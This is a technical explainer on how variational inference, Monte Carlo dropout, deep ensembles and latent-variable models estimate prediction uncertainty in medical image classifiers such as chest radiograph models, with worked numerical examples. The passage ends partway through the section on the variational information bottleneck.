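# Prediction uncertainty from variational inference in medical image diagnosis

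## What a diagnostic classifier reports and what it leaves out

Variational inference approximates the calculations of Bayesian statistics, which expresses knowledge as probabilities and revises them as data come in. In medical imaging, researchers use it to build neural networks that diagnose each image and estimate how uncertain the diagnosis is. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's answers match a set of labelled examples. Ordinary networks already attach a probability to each diagnosis, but variational methods are meant to capture uncertainty that this probability leaves out.

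In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital and trained networks to classify them. Each network takes one radiograph at 320 by 320 pixels and outputs fourteen probabilities, one for each entry on a fixed list that includes an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and air in the space around them (pneumothorax). On 500 test cases that five radiologists had labelled by consensus, the best model outperformed all three radiologists in the comparison on three of the five findings examined.

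A doctor in an emergency department who sees "pneumothorax, 0.85" beside a film must decide whether to act on it, ask for another image or ignore it. The doctor cannot tell from a classifier's good average performance whether it is right about this film. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran two classifiers on films from the American hospital that supplied their training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged as present were false alarms. The models' confidence helped only a little in distinguishing correct flags from false alarms. A randomly chosen correct flag had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 61% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

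Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical systems should communicate the uncertainty of each prediction and be able to abstain when it is high. Patients seem to want this information too. Those consulted for *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* generally wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was.

### Softmax confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the highest, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. Because findings on a chest film can occur together, the network usually applies a similar function to each finding separately, and the confidence is the probability of the more probable answer, present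 or absent.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10, 9 and 8 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10, so an image that fits every class badly can get the same confidence as one that fits a class well. The probabilities must also add up to one, so a classifier for skin conditions, given a photograph of a carpet, will still divide 100% of the probability among skin conditions.

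A classifier's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same set of everyday photographs. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deep network was more accurate but much too confident. The paper suggests that the training objective is responsible, though it doesn't claim to have shown the cause. The objective rewards probability placed on the correct label, so a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its score by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, which makes them too high on new images.

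Overconfidence is common but not universal. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) covers underconfident models, and Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, found two chest radiograph networks slightly underconfident on films from the hospital where they were trained. But on films from a different hospital system, the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the network and the finding. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out images. When fitted on the original hospital's films, it sharpened the probabilities and raised the average confidence in these wrong answers to between 0.74 and 0.86. The fit used only 202 films, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but confidence rose in all four comparisons.

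A classifier's confidence does not have to fall as images become less familiar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive signals on and blocks negative ones. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. An input that is scaled up far enough stays within a single region, where the class scores and the gaps between them grow in proportion to distance. The softmax confidence therefore approaches 1 for almost any input as it is scaled up. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to real radiographs, but it rules out any general guarantee that unfamiliar inputs get low confidence.

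Softmax confidence is still a hard baseline to beat. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores, some of them Bayesian, on six medical image datasets and found none consistently better than softmax at detecting the classifier's mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger study that also included images unlike the training data, and the plain softmax score performed best overall. New methods for detecting errors should therefore be compared with softmax confidence, which the classifier already produces.

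### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is about its output for a particular image. If a classifier gives a chest film a 0.5 probability of pneumothorax, its predictive uncertainty is the highest possible for a yes-or-no finding. At 0.99, it is very low. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one answer and largest when it considers the answers equally likely. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) notes that borderline evidence, image noise and unfamiliar data can all raise predictive uncertainty. The entropy value alone does not show which of them did. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, helped popularize dividing uncertainty by source.

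Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the image or its label. For example, one radiologist may read a faint shadow at the base of a lung as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and another may read it as nothing. Adding more films of the same kind to the training set will not make that shadow any clearer. Such cases are common. When Irvin and colleagues extracted labels from Stanford's written radiology reports, 12.78% of the training studies mentioned consolidation in uncertain terms, and only 6.78% mentioned it as definitely present. Developers often convert uncertain labels to a plain yes or no before training, so some of this doubt never reaches the network. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, counted every uncertain label as a yes.

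More data of the same kind do not remove aleatoric uncertainty, but a different kind of measurement may. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that adding a new feature to the input changes the prediction problem. A side view or a CT scan, for example, might resolve the uncertainty about the faint shadow.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data could reduce. In diagnosis, it arises when a patient has a disease that is missing from the training set. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from remote dermatology consultations, where 26 common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases. The remaining cases came from rarer conditions, 199 of them in the dataset, some with a single example. A classifier with 26 outputs has no output for these rarer conditions, so it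 must spread its probability over the 26 it covers. The organisers of a chest radiograph competition deliberately recreated this problem by withholding six findings from training, including goitre and bulla (an air pocket in the lung), and then testing entrants' models on films that showed them (*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, 2026).

Whether more data helps depends on where it comes from. Another million films from a hospital that never sees a disease will teach a network nothing about that disease, while a few films from elsewhere may help a great deal. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, in an extreme case, some uncertainty that is not noise survives any amount of data from the usual source and disappears after a single observation obtained in another way.

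Doctors need to know which kind of uncertainty they face because each calls for a different response. An ambiguous film calls for another view or another test, while an unfamiliar one calls for setting the machine's answer aside and consulting someone who knows the condition. Fan (2025) makes a similar point in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, where a surgeon may care less about how large the uncertainty is than about whether it comes from scarce data on certain patients, a flaw in the image or the model itself. Softmax confidence cannot separate these sources because it captures only aleatoric uncertainty, according to the review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (2022).

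### Averaging over plausible models

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, but many quite different settings may fit the same training images about equally well and still give different predictions for a new image. The Bayesian approach keeps all of these settings.

It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that states how plausible each setting is before any data come in. Kendall and Gal give the common choice, a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior plausibility of each setting by the probability which that setting gives to the training labels, and rescales the result so that it adds up to one. This is the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. To classify a new image, one averages the answers of all the settings, each counted according to its posterior plausibility:

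$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here x is the new image, y is a possible diagnosis, D is the training data, and w is one setting of all the network's weights. p(y | x, w) is the ordinary softmax output of the network with weights w, and p(w | D) is the posterior over the weights.

For two hypothetical films, averaging the predictions of all plausible networks gives a probability of 0.5 for pneumothorax. On film A, every network gives 0.5 because the film itself is ambiguous, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. On film B, half the networks give 0.98 and the other half 0.02. In a Bayesian model, this kind of disagreement between confident networks is epistemic uncertainty. A hospital with only one of these networks would see either 0.98 or 0.02 for film B, with no sign that other plausible networks give the opposite result.

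A popular measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. In bits, where an even toss-up has an entropy of 1, film A has 1 − 1 = 0 and film B has about 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) warns that with limited training data this difference only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimate may be very poor. The paper also finds that researchers use "epistemic" for several mathematically different quantities, so two studies that both report it may not have measured the same thing.

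Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network. The rescaling step in Bayes' rule requires another integral, over every possible setting of the weights, with one dimension per weight, and the network's output depends on its weights in too complicated a way for an exact formula. Trying just ten values for each weight in a network of 100 weights would mean checking 10^100 settings against the whole training set, and networks that read radiographs have millions of weights. Variational inference instead replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, from which a computer can draw a manageable number of networks and average their predictions.

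The standard alternative to variational inference is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method trains several networks separately, five by default, from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. It needs no explicit prior or posterior, and it uses disagreement among the networks as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

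Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also point out that better computation would not fix every limit of Bayesian averaging. The quality of the average depends on the prior, which people often choose for convenience, and even an exact average is not guaranteed to be reliable when the images in use differ from those in training.

### Calibration, error detection and better decisions

The value of an uncertainty estimate depends on whether it is calibrated, whether it is higher for the model's wrong answers than for its right ones, and whether clinicians who see it make better decisions. An estimate can meet one of these criteria without meeting the next.

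Suppose a classifier diagnoses 100 films and gets 80 right. If it assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every film, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help find the 20 mistakes. Suppose instead that it assigns 0.96 to 50 films, of which 48 are right, and 0.64 to the other 50, of which 32 are right. It is still calibrated, and 18 of the 20 mistakes are now in the lower-confidence half. If a doctor takes over that half and gets 45 right, the total rises from 80 correct diagnoses to 93. If those films are also hard for people and the doctor gets only 32 right, the total stays at 80, despite the time spent reading 50 films.

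A classifier's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even when it is poorly calibrated. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that make identical predictions on 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence matches its true chance of being right, and the second model's confidence is the same numbers compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with a score of 0.82 where 0.5 is chance, because compressing the numbers did not change how the cases rank by confidence.

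One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only 0.022 for pneumothorax at the new hospital, but its mean confidence in its wrong answers was 0.83. Pneumothorax is fairly rare, so a network that confidently answers "absent" is usually right, and its confident mistakes probably have little effect on the average.

Confident mistakes matter most in medical use because they give nobody a reason to check. *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) describes a scheme that sorts predictions by whether they are right or wrong and certain or uncertain. A wrong prediction with high uncertainty can still prompt a second look, while a right one with high uncertainty takes up some time for the person reading the image.

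Experiments with clinicians are needed to show whether they do check and whether checking helps them, but for a long time few researchers ran any. The 2022 review covered 22 studies of uncertainty in medical image classification and left the benefit to doctors working alongside such systems for future work. The studies often scored a method without involving doctors, by discarding the images with the highest estimated uncertainty and measuring the classifier's accuracy on the rest.

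## How variational inference over network weights yields uncertainty

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior, without computing the posterior itself.

### The evidence lower bound

Let q(w) be a candidate distribution over the weights w. The usual measure of how far it lies from the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of a log ratio over weights drawn from q:

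$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 with the subscript q means an average over draws from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Bayes' rule says that p(w | D) equals p(D | w) p(w) / p(D). Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the training labels, p(w) is the prior, and p(D), which statisticians call the evidence, is the average of p(D | w) over the prior. Substituting the rule into the divergence and rearranging gives

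$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)]$$

Computing the evidence is infeasible for a large network, but the evidence does not depend on q. The left-hand side is therefore constant, and any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

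Suppose a network has a single weight that can only be 0 or 1, and the prior gives each value a probability of 0.5. The training labels have probability 0.2 if the weight is 0 and 0.6 if it is 1. The evidence is then 0.4, its natural logarithm is −0.92, and the posterior is 0.25 for 0 and 0.75 for 1. A candidate q that splits its probability evenly has an ELBO of −1.06 and a divergence from the posterior of 0.14, which add up to the log evidence of −0.92. Moving q to 0.25 and 0.75 raises the ELBO to −0.92 and brings the divergence to zero, so maximizing the ELBO finds the posterior in this example.

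The first term of the ELBO is the average log probability that networks drawn from q assign to the correct labels, so it rewards fit. The second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. Without this penalty, the best q would put all its probability on the single best-fitting network, and the alternatives that represent epistemic uncertainty would disappear.

Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, interprets the same two terms as the length of a message. The misfit is the information needed to send the training labels to someone who already has the images and the network, and the penalty is the information needed to describe the weights. A weight takes little information to describe if its exact value matters little for the labels.

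### A mean and a deviation for every weight

Researchers first proposed variational inference for neural networks in 1993, but for years it needed exact formulas that existed only for very simple designs. Graves gave up on exact formulas and estimated the averages by drawing random weights, which works for most networks. Each weight gets its own bell curve, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and varies independently of the others. This is the mean-field approximation. If the prior is also a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is a sum over weights of

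$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_i} + \frac{(\mu_i - \mu)^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.93 units to the penalty. Widening its standard deviation to 0.5 reduces this to 0.44, and a weight that stays at the prior adds nothing. Training therefore narrows a weight's bell curve only where the gain in fit outweighs the added penalty. Every extra training image adds to the fit term, while the penalty counts once, so the curves generally narrow as data accumulate, and the network's epistemic uncertainty shrinks.

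Graves tested the method on a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights. The network made 23.8 errors per 100 speech sounds, against 27.1 with ordinary training, but needed 384 passes through the training data instead of 44. Graves was aiming for accuracy and found that predicting with only the mean of each weight worked well, but this discards the spread that an uncertainty estimate depends on.

Most later work follows the recipe in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015), known as Bayes by Backprop. Ordinary training calculates how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A randomly drawn weight seems to break this procedure, because a random draw has no slope with respect to the mean and deviation behind it. Blundell and colleagues put all the randomness into a separate noise value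 ε, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and deviation 1:

$$w = \mu + \ln(1 + e^{\rho}) \cdot \varepsilon$$

The adjustable numbers are μ and ρ, and the logarithm converts ρ into a deviation that is always positive. With μ = 0.5, ρ = −2.25 and a noise draw of 1.2, the deviation is 0.10 and the weight is 0.62. Once ε has a value, w is an ordinary function of μ and ρ, and the standard calculation goes through. One training step then runs as follows:

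1. Draw a noise value for every weight and compute the weights.
2. Run a batch of images through the resulting network and measure the misfit to the labels.
3. Add the penalty for divergence from the prior.
4. Adjust every μ and ρ to reduce the total.

If the misfit grows whichever way the noise moves a particular weight, the updates shrink that weight's deviation.

Because each training step uses only one batch of images, developers must spread the penalty over the batches. Graves divides it equally. Blundell and colleagues suggest putting most of it on the early batches of each pass, so that with ten batches the first gets about half the penalty and the last about a thousandth. They reason that the prior should matter most before the network has seen many images.

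Graves resets the prior's mean and width to the best-fitting values after every update. Blundell and colleagues instead fix the prior in advance as a mixture of a wide and a narrow bell curve, both centred on zero. They tried tuning it during training but got worse results, which they attribute to the prior adapting quickly to the network's poor initial weights and then keeping the weights near those values. The choice of prior directly affects the uncertainty estimate, since the prior determines the standard deviation of any weight that the images do not constrain.

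*Explanation and Use of Uncertainty Quantified by Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Thiagarajan, Khairnar and Ghosh, 2021) applies this method to breast cancer diagnosis. Its network classifies 50-by-50-pixel patches of stained tissue as showing invasive ductal carcinoma or not. Each weight in the small filters that the network slides across a patch is a bell curve instead of a fixed number.

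### Predicting with sampled weights

After training, the integral from the previous section becomes an average over S draws:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim q(w)$$

The computer draws a complete set of weights, runs the image through the network and records the softmax probabilities, doing this S times in all. The average of the S outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates how much the prediction depends on which weights were drawn.

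A mean-field network stores a mean and a deviation for each weight, twice as many numbers as an ordinary network of the same size, and it runs S times per image instead of once. It can still be smaller than a conventional network. Thiagarajan and colleagues' Bayesian network has 1.86 million parameters, while the conventional one they compared it with, which reused a network trained on other images, has 134 million.

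The repeated runs are harder to avoid. In *SoftDropConnect (SDC)*, Lyu, Whitlow and Wang (2022) used 100 runs for each brain scan they tested. Using fewer runs can make the prediction worse than not sampling. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) tested a variational network on everyday photographs. It was right 77.2% of the time with every weight at its mean, 76.4% with two draws averaged, and 76.9% with four.

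### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is an older training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally stop using it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running each image through the network T times with different units switched off, and using the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

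They justify this by showing that dropout training performs a kind of variational inference. Silencing a unit sets its outgoing weights to zero, so each draw of silenced units is a draw of weights from a distribution q in which every weight is either at its learned value or at zero. The ordinary dropout loss, with its usual penalty on large weights, then approximates the negative ELBO for a probability model called a deep Gaussian process. The result requires dropout before every layer of weights. It also ties the strength of the penalty to the width of the prior and the number of training images, so a developer who chooses the penalty for accuracy alone also chooses a prior unintentionally.

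Leaving dropout on at prediction time needs no extra parameters and works on existing networks that were trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements. Far beyond the years in the training data, an ordinary dropout network predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the prediction was still implausible, but repeated runs gave widely different values, indicating high uncertainty.

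In this method, the dropout rate alone determines how much a weight varies relative to its mean. Suppose a weight has the learned value 0.6 and the dropout rate is 10%. The weight is 0.6 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, so its mean is 0.54 and its standard deviation is 0.18, a third of the mean. At a given dropout rate, this ratio is the same for every weight that dropout affects, whether the training set holds a thousand films or a million. At a rate of 50%, it is one. Training can still change how much the predictions vary, by arranging the weights so that dropping a unit matters less, but it cannot make one weight relatively more certain than another.

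Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of the fixed dropout rate. They note that two later methods, Variational Dropout and Concrete Dropout, learn the rate from the data, though Concrete Dropout learns one rate per layer, while mean-field inference learns a standard deviation for every weight.

The fixed spread also complicates comparisons between methods. Lyu and colleagues multiplied each connection by a random number instead of switching units off, and their best version drew the numbers from between 0.5 and 1. They report more accurate results and much lower epistemic uncertainty than with dropout. But these numbers give each weight a spread of only 19% of its mean, so some of the drop in uncertainty may come from the narrower noise rather than from what the network has learned.

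### Variational layers inside an ordinary network

Making only a few layers variational and keeping the remaining weights as single numbers reduces computation. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that this need not worsen performance. They compared fully and partly random networks on eight datasets, using four ways of approximating the posterior, and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. In one small example, a network with only its first hidden layer random represented the uncertainty as well as a fully random one and trained about seven times faster.

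Sharma and colleagues also prove that a network with only a few random numbers can reproduce essentially any continuous distribution of outcomes. For diagnostic classifiers, this theorem is a weaker argument than the experiments. An ordinary softmax network can already output any set of class probabilities, and that ability doesn't show whether a classifier expresses its own lack of knowledge.

Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury (2025), in *Variational Visible Layers*, apply the idea to medical images by making only the first layer, the last layer or both variational. They train some of these networks from scratch and convert others from ordinary trained networks. To convert a network, they replace each fixed weight in the chosen layer with a bell curve centred on its trained value and continue training at a lower learning rate. The rest of the network can either stay frozen or keep adjusting.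 In principle, a hospital could use this method to add uncertainty estimates to an existing classifier without training a new one.

The table gives the computational requirements for five draws, or five networks for an ensemble. The dropout row follows from Gal and Ghahramani's account, and the other rows come from Abboud and colleagues.

| Method | Numbers to store | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
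| Ordinary network | one per weight | 1 run |
| Deep ensemble | five per weight | 5 runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one per weight | 5 runs |
| All layers variational | two per weight | 5 runs |
| Only the first layer variational | one per weight, two in the first layer | 5 runs |
| Only the last layer variational | one per weight, two in the last layer | 1 run, plus 4 repeats of the last layer |

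Converting only the last layer adds little computation because the layers before it give the same result in every run, so they need to run only once. Noise in the first layer changes everything that follows, so the whole network must run again for each sample. Based on tests covered in a later section, Abboud and colleagues recommend converting only the last layer where speed matters and both the first and last layers for detecting errors.

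A developer who converts a trained network must still decide how wide the new bell curves should be. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (2019) centres both the prior and the starting distribution on the trained weights, and sets the starting spread as a percentage of each weight. Abboud and colleagues multiply the divergence penalty by the share of the network's parameters that are variational, so that the penalty doesn't overwhelm the fit and the developer doesn't have to tune it. But the ELBO has no such multiplier, and adding one trains the network towards a distribution other than the Bayesian posterior. The spread of a converted network's answers therefore depends partly on conventions like these.

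### Optimisers for large networks

Mean-field training worked on small networks long before it worked on large ones. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) attribute this to its having twice as many parameters to adjust as ordinary training, and to the noise that random draws add to every step. Their method, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), builds the variational calculation into the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

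Adam, a standard optimiser, keeps a running measure of the size of each weight's recent slopes and uses it to scale that weight's steps. IVON keeps a similar running number h, an estimate of how sharply the loss curves as the weight moves, and uses it both to scale the steps and to set the deviation:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}}$$

Here δ is a small constant that represents the prior, and λ is usually the number of training examples. If h + δ is 0.01, a weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 after training on 10,000 images and 0.01 after training on a million. With dropout, each weight's standard deviation relative to its mean would be the same in both cases. Because the optimiser computes h anyway, training takes almost the same amount of compute as with Adam.

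Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a network of about 26 million weights on 1.2 million everyday photographs. Averaged over 64 draws of the weights, its predictions were right 77.5% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.022. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, reached 75.2% with a gap of 0.066, and plain gradient descent reached 76.6% with a gap of 0.038. In a comparison on a smaller set of photographs, IVON was more accurate than Bayes by Backprop (92.7% against 91.1%) and better calibrated (a gap of 0.008 against 0.053). Monte Carlo dropout matched IVON's calibration, with 91.9% accuracy. A deep ensemble of five networks was more accurate than all three, at 93.6%, but training it takes five times as much computation.

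Later papers adapt IVON to particular uses. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies it only to the small set of weights that developers add when they adapt a large pretrained model, which gives another form of partly variational network. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) combines it with differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training record. This could matter for models trained on patient data.

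Shen and colleagues found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using statistics from the current batch of images. Such layers are common in image networks, and every model in Abboud and colleagues' study has them. IVON has succeeded on large networks, but *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON's calculation broke down in 14 of 20 attempts on a tiny network of 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

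Developers can also change the reported uncertainty by adjusting the setting λ. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers it to make a model's outputs more varied, while a value above the number of training examples narrows the spread. Anyone comparing the epistemic uncertainty of two models trained with IVON needs to know the λ used for each.

Training now takes about as much computation as usual, so the main extra computation left is the repeated runs at prediction time. Wieczorek and colleagues replace them with a single run that carries a mean and a variance through every layer. When a layer multiplies a signal by a weight, the computer can calculate the variance of the product from the means and variances of the two, without sampling. This requires treating quantities as independent when they are not, and the error builds up from layer to layer. The researchers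 correct for it with a few scaling factors fitted on held-out images.

On one set of photographs, their method could answer 56.9% of the images while keeping its error rate to 1%. The figure was 56.0% when averaging four draws and 52.8% when using only the means. The method's single run took about 2.6 times as long as one ordinary draw. These tests used everyday photographs, and the method's value for radiographs or tissue slides has not yet been shown.

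### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Whatever method produces them, the S sets of probabilities for an image yield three numbers. The *predictive entropy* is the entropy of the averaged probabilities and measures total uncertainty. The *expected entropy* is the average of the entropies of the separate runs, and researchers use it as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them, already introduced as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, is the *mutual information*:

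$$\mathrm{MI} = H\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_s\right] - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H[p_s], \qquad H[p] = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

p_s is the set of class probabilities from run s, k counts the classes, and the base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. Four runs on each of three hypothetical images, for a disease that is either present or absent, show how the values vary.

| Image | Probability of disease in each run | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
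|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Images A and B have the same average prediction, 0.5, and the same total uncertainty, 1 bit. In image B, each run is confident, with an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement between runs. This remainder is the mutual information, which *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) expresses as the average divergence of each run's prediction from the averaged one. Every run in image B diverges from the average by 0.71 bits, while every run in image A matches it exactly.

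The pattern in image A is meant to show a clinician that the film is inconclusive. The clinician can treat the 0.5 as the actual probability for patients with similar films and look for other evidence.

The 0.5 for image B arises only because the training data are consistent with two opposite readings of the image, so the clinician should not rely on it. Image B is also the more useful one to label and add to the training set, because its true diagnosis would be strong evidence against half of the sampled networks. Researchers used mutual information to choose which examples to label before they used it to explain predictions, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that it is better suited to choosing examples than to estimating how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove.

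Entropy doesn't reflect the stakes of a diagnosis. A 10% chance of cancer and a 90% chance both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, although a missed cancer and a false alarm do very different harm. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues more generally that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision and the consequences of each mistake.

Some medical studies split the variance of the prediction instead of its entropy. Thiagarajan and colleagues take the average of p(1 − p) over the runs as the aleatoric part and the variance of p between runs as the epistemic part. For image A this gives 0.25 and 0, and for image B about 0.05 and 0.20. With either method, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for image A and mostly epistemic for image B. But variance and entropy are on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one cannot be used for the other.

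The number of runs also matters. Suppose half of the networks in the distribution over weights give a film 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. Four draws will all come from the same half one time in eight, and the clinician will then see a confident 0.95 or 0.05 with a mutual information of zero, as for image C. This happens one time in sixteen with five draws, the number Abboud and colleagues used, and one time in 512 with ten.

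## How latent-variable models yield uncertainty

The predictions of the networks in the previous section are uncertain because the networks' weights vary from run to run. Latent-variable models usually keep the weights fixed and describe each image by a short list of hidden numbers. Their predictions are uncertain because those numbers are not known exactly.

### A hidden code for each image

The best-known model of this kind is the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) proposed in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It assumes that each image is generated in two steps. First, a list of hidden numbers z, called the code, is drawn at random, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pixels x are then generated from the code, with some random variation. For a chest X-ray, the code might capture the size of the heart or how deeply the patient had breathed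 in. But nobody assigns these meanings, and the features learned in training may have no name.

Many codes could have produced the same film, and the exact posterior over them is as infeasible to compute as the posterior over weights. The model approximates it with a network called the encoder, which takes an image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code. Together these define a distribution q(z | x). A second network, the decoder, takes a code and outputs a distribution over pixel values, p(x | z). The argument that gave the ELBO for weights gives one for each image:

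$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)]$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from codes drawn for it. The second term penalizes code distributions that differ from the prior p(z), using the same formula as for a weight whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number in the code, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.82. A mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 give no penalty, but the number then carries no information about the image. Training adjusts both networks together, using the noise trick from Bayes by Backprop to draw the codes. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough with batches of 100 images.

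The standard deviation of a random weight describes the network and narrows as training data accumulate, whereas the standard deviation of a code describes a single image. Each added training image brings its own penalty and its own fit term, so the balance between the two for any one image stays much the same. If an image's pixels leave part of its code undetermined, the code's standard deviation stays wide however large the training set becomes. This uncertainty is closer to aleatoric than to epistemic. Kingma and Welling's main method gives each weight a single best value, so it does not represent uncertainty about the networks themselves.

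The spread of the code also does not by itself measure uncertainty about a diagnosis, because a plain variational autoencoder is trained without diagnostic labels. A film's code may be very uncertain in ways unrelated to disease.

### Classifying from samples of the code

The variational information bottleneck, which Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaces the decoder with a classifier p(y | z) that predicts the label from the code. Training minimizes

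$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[-\log p(y \mid z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)]$$

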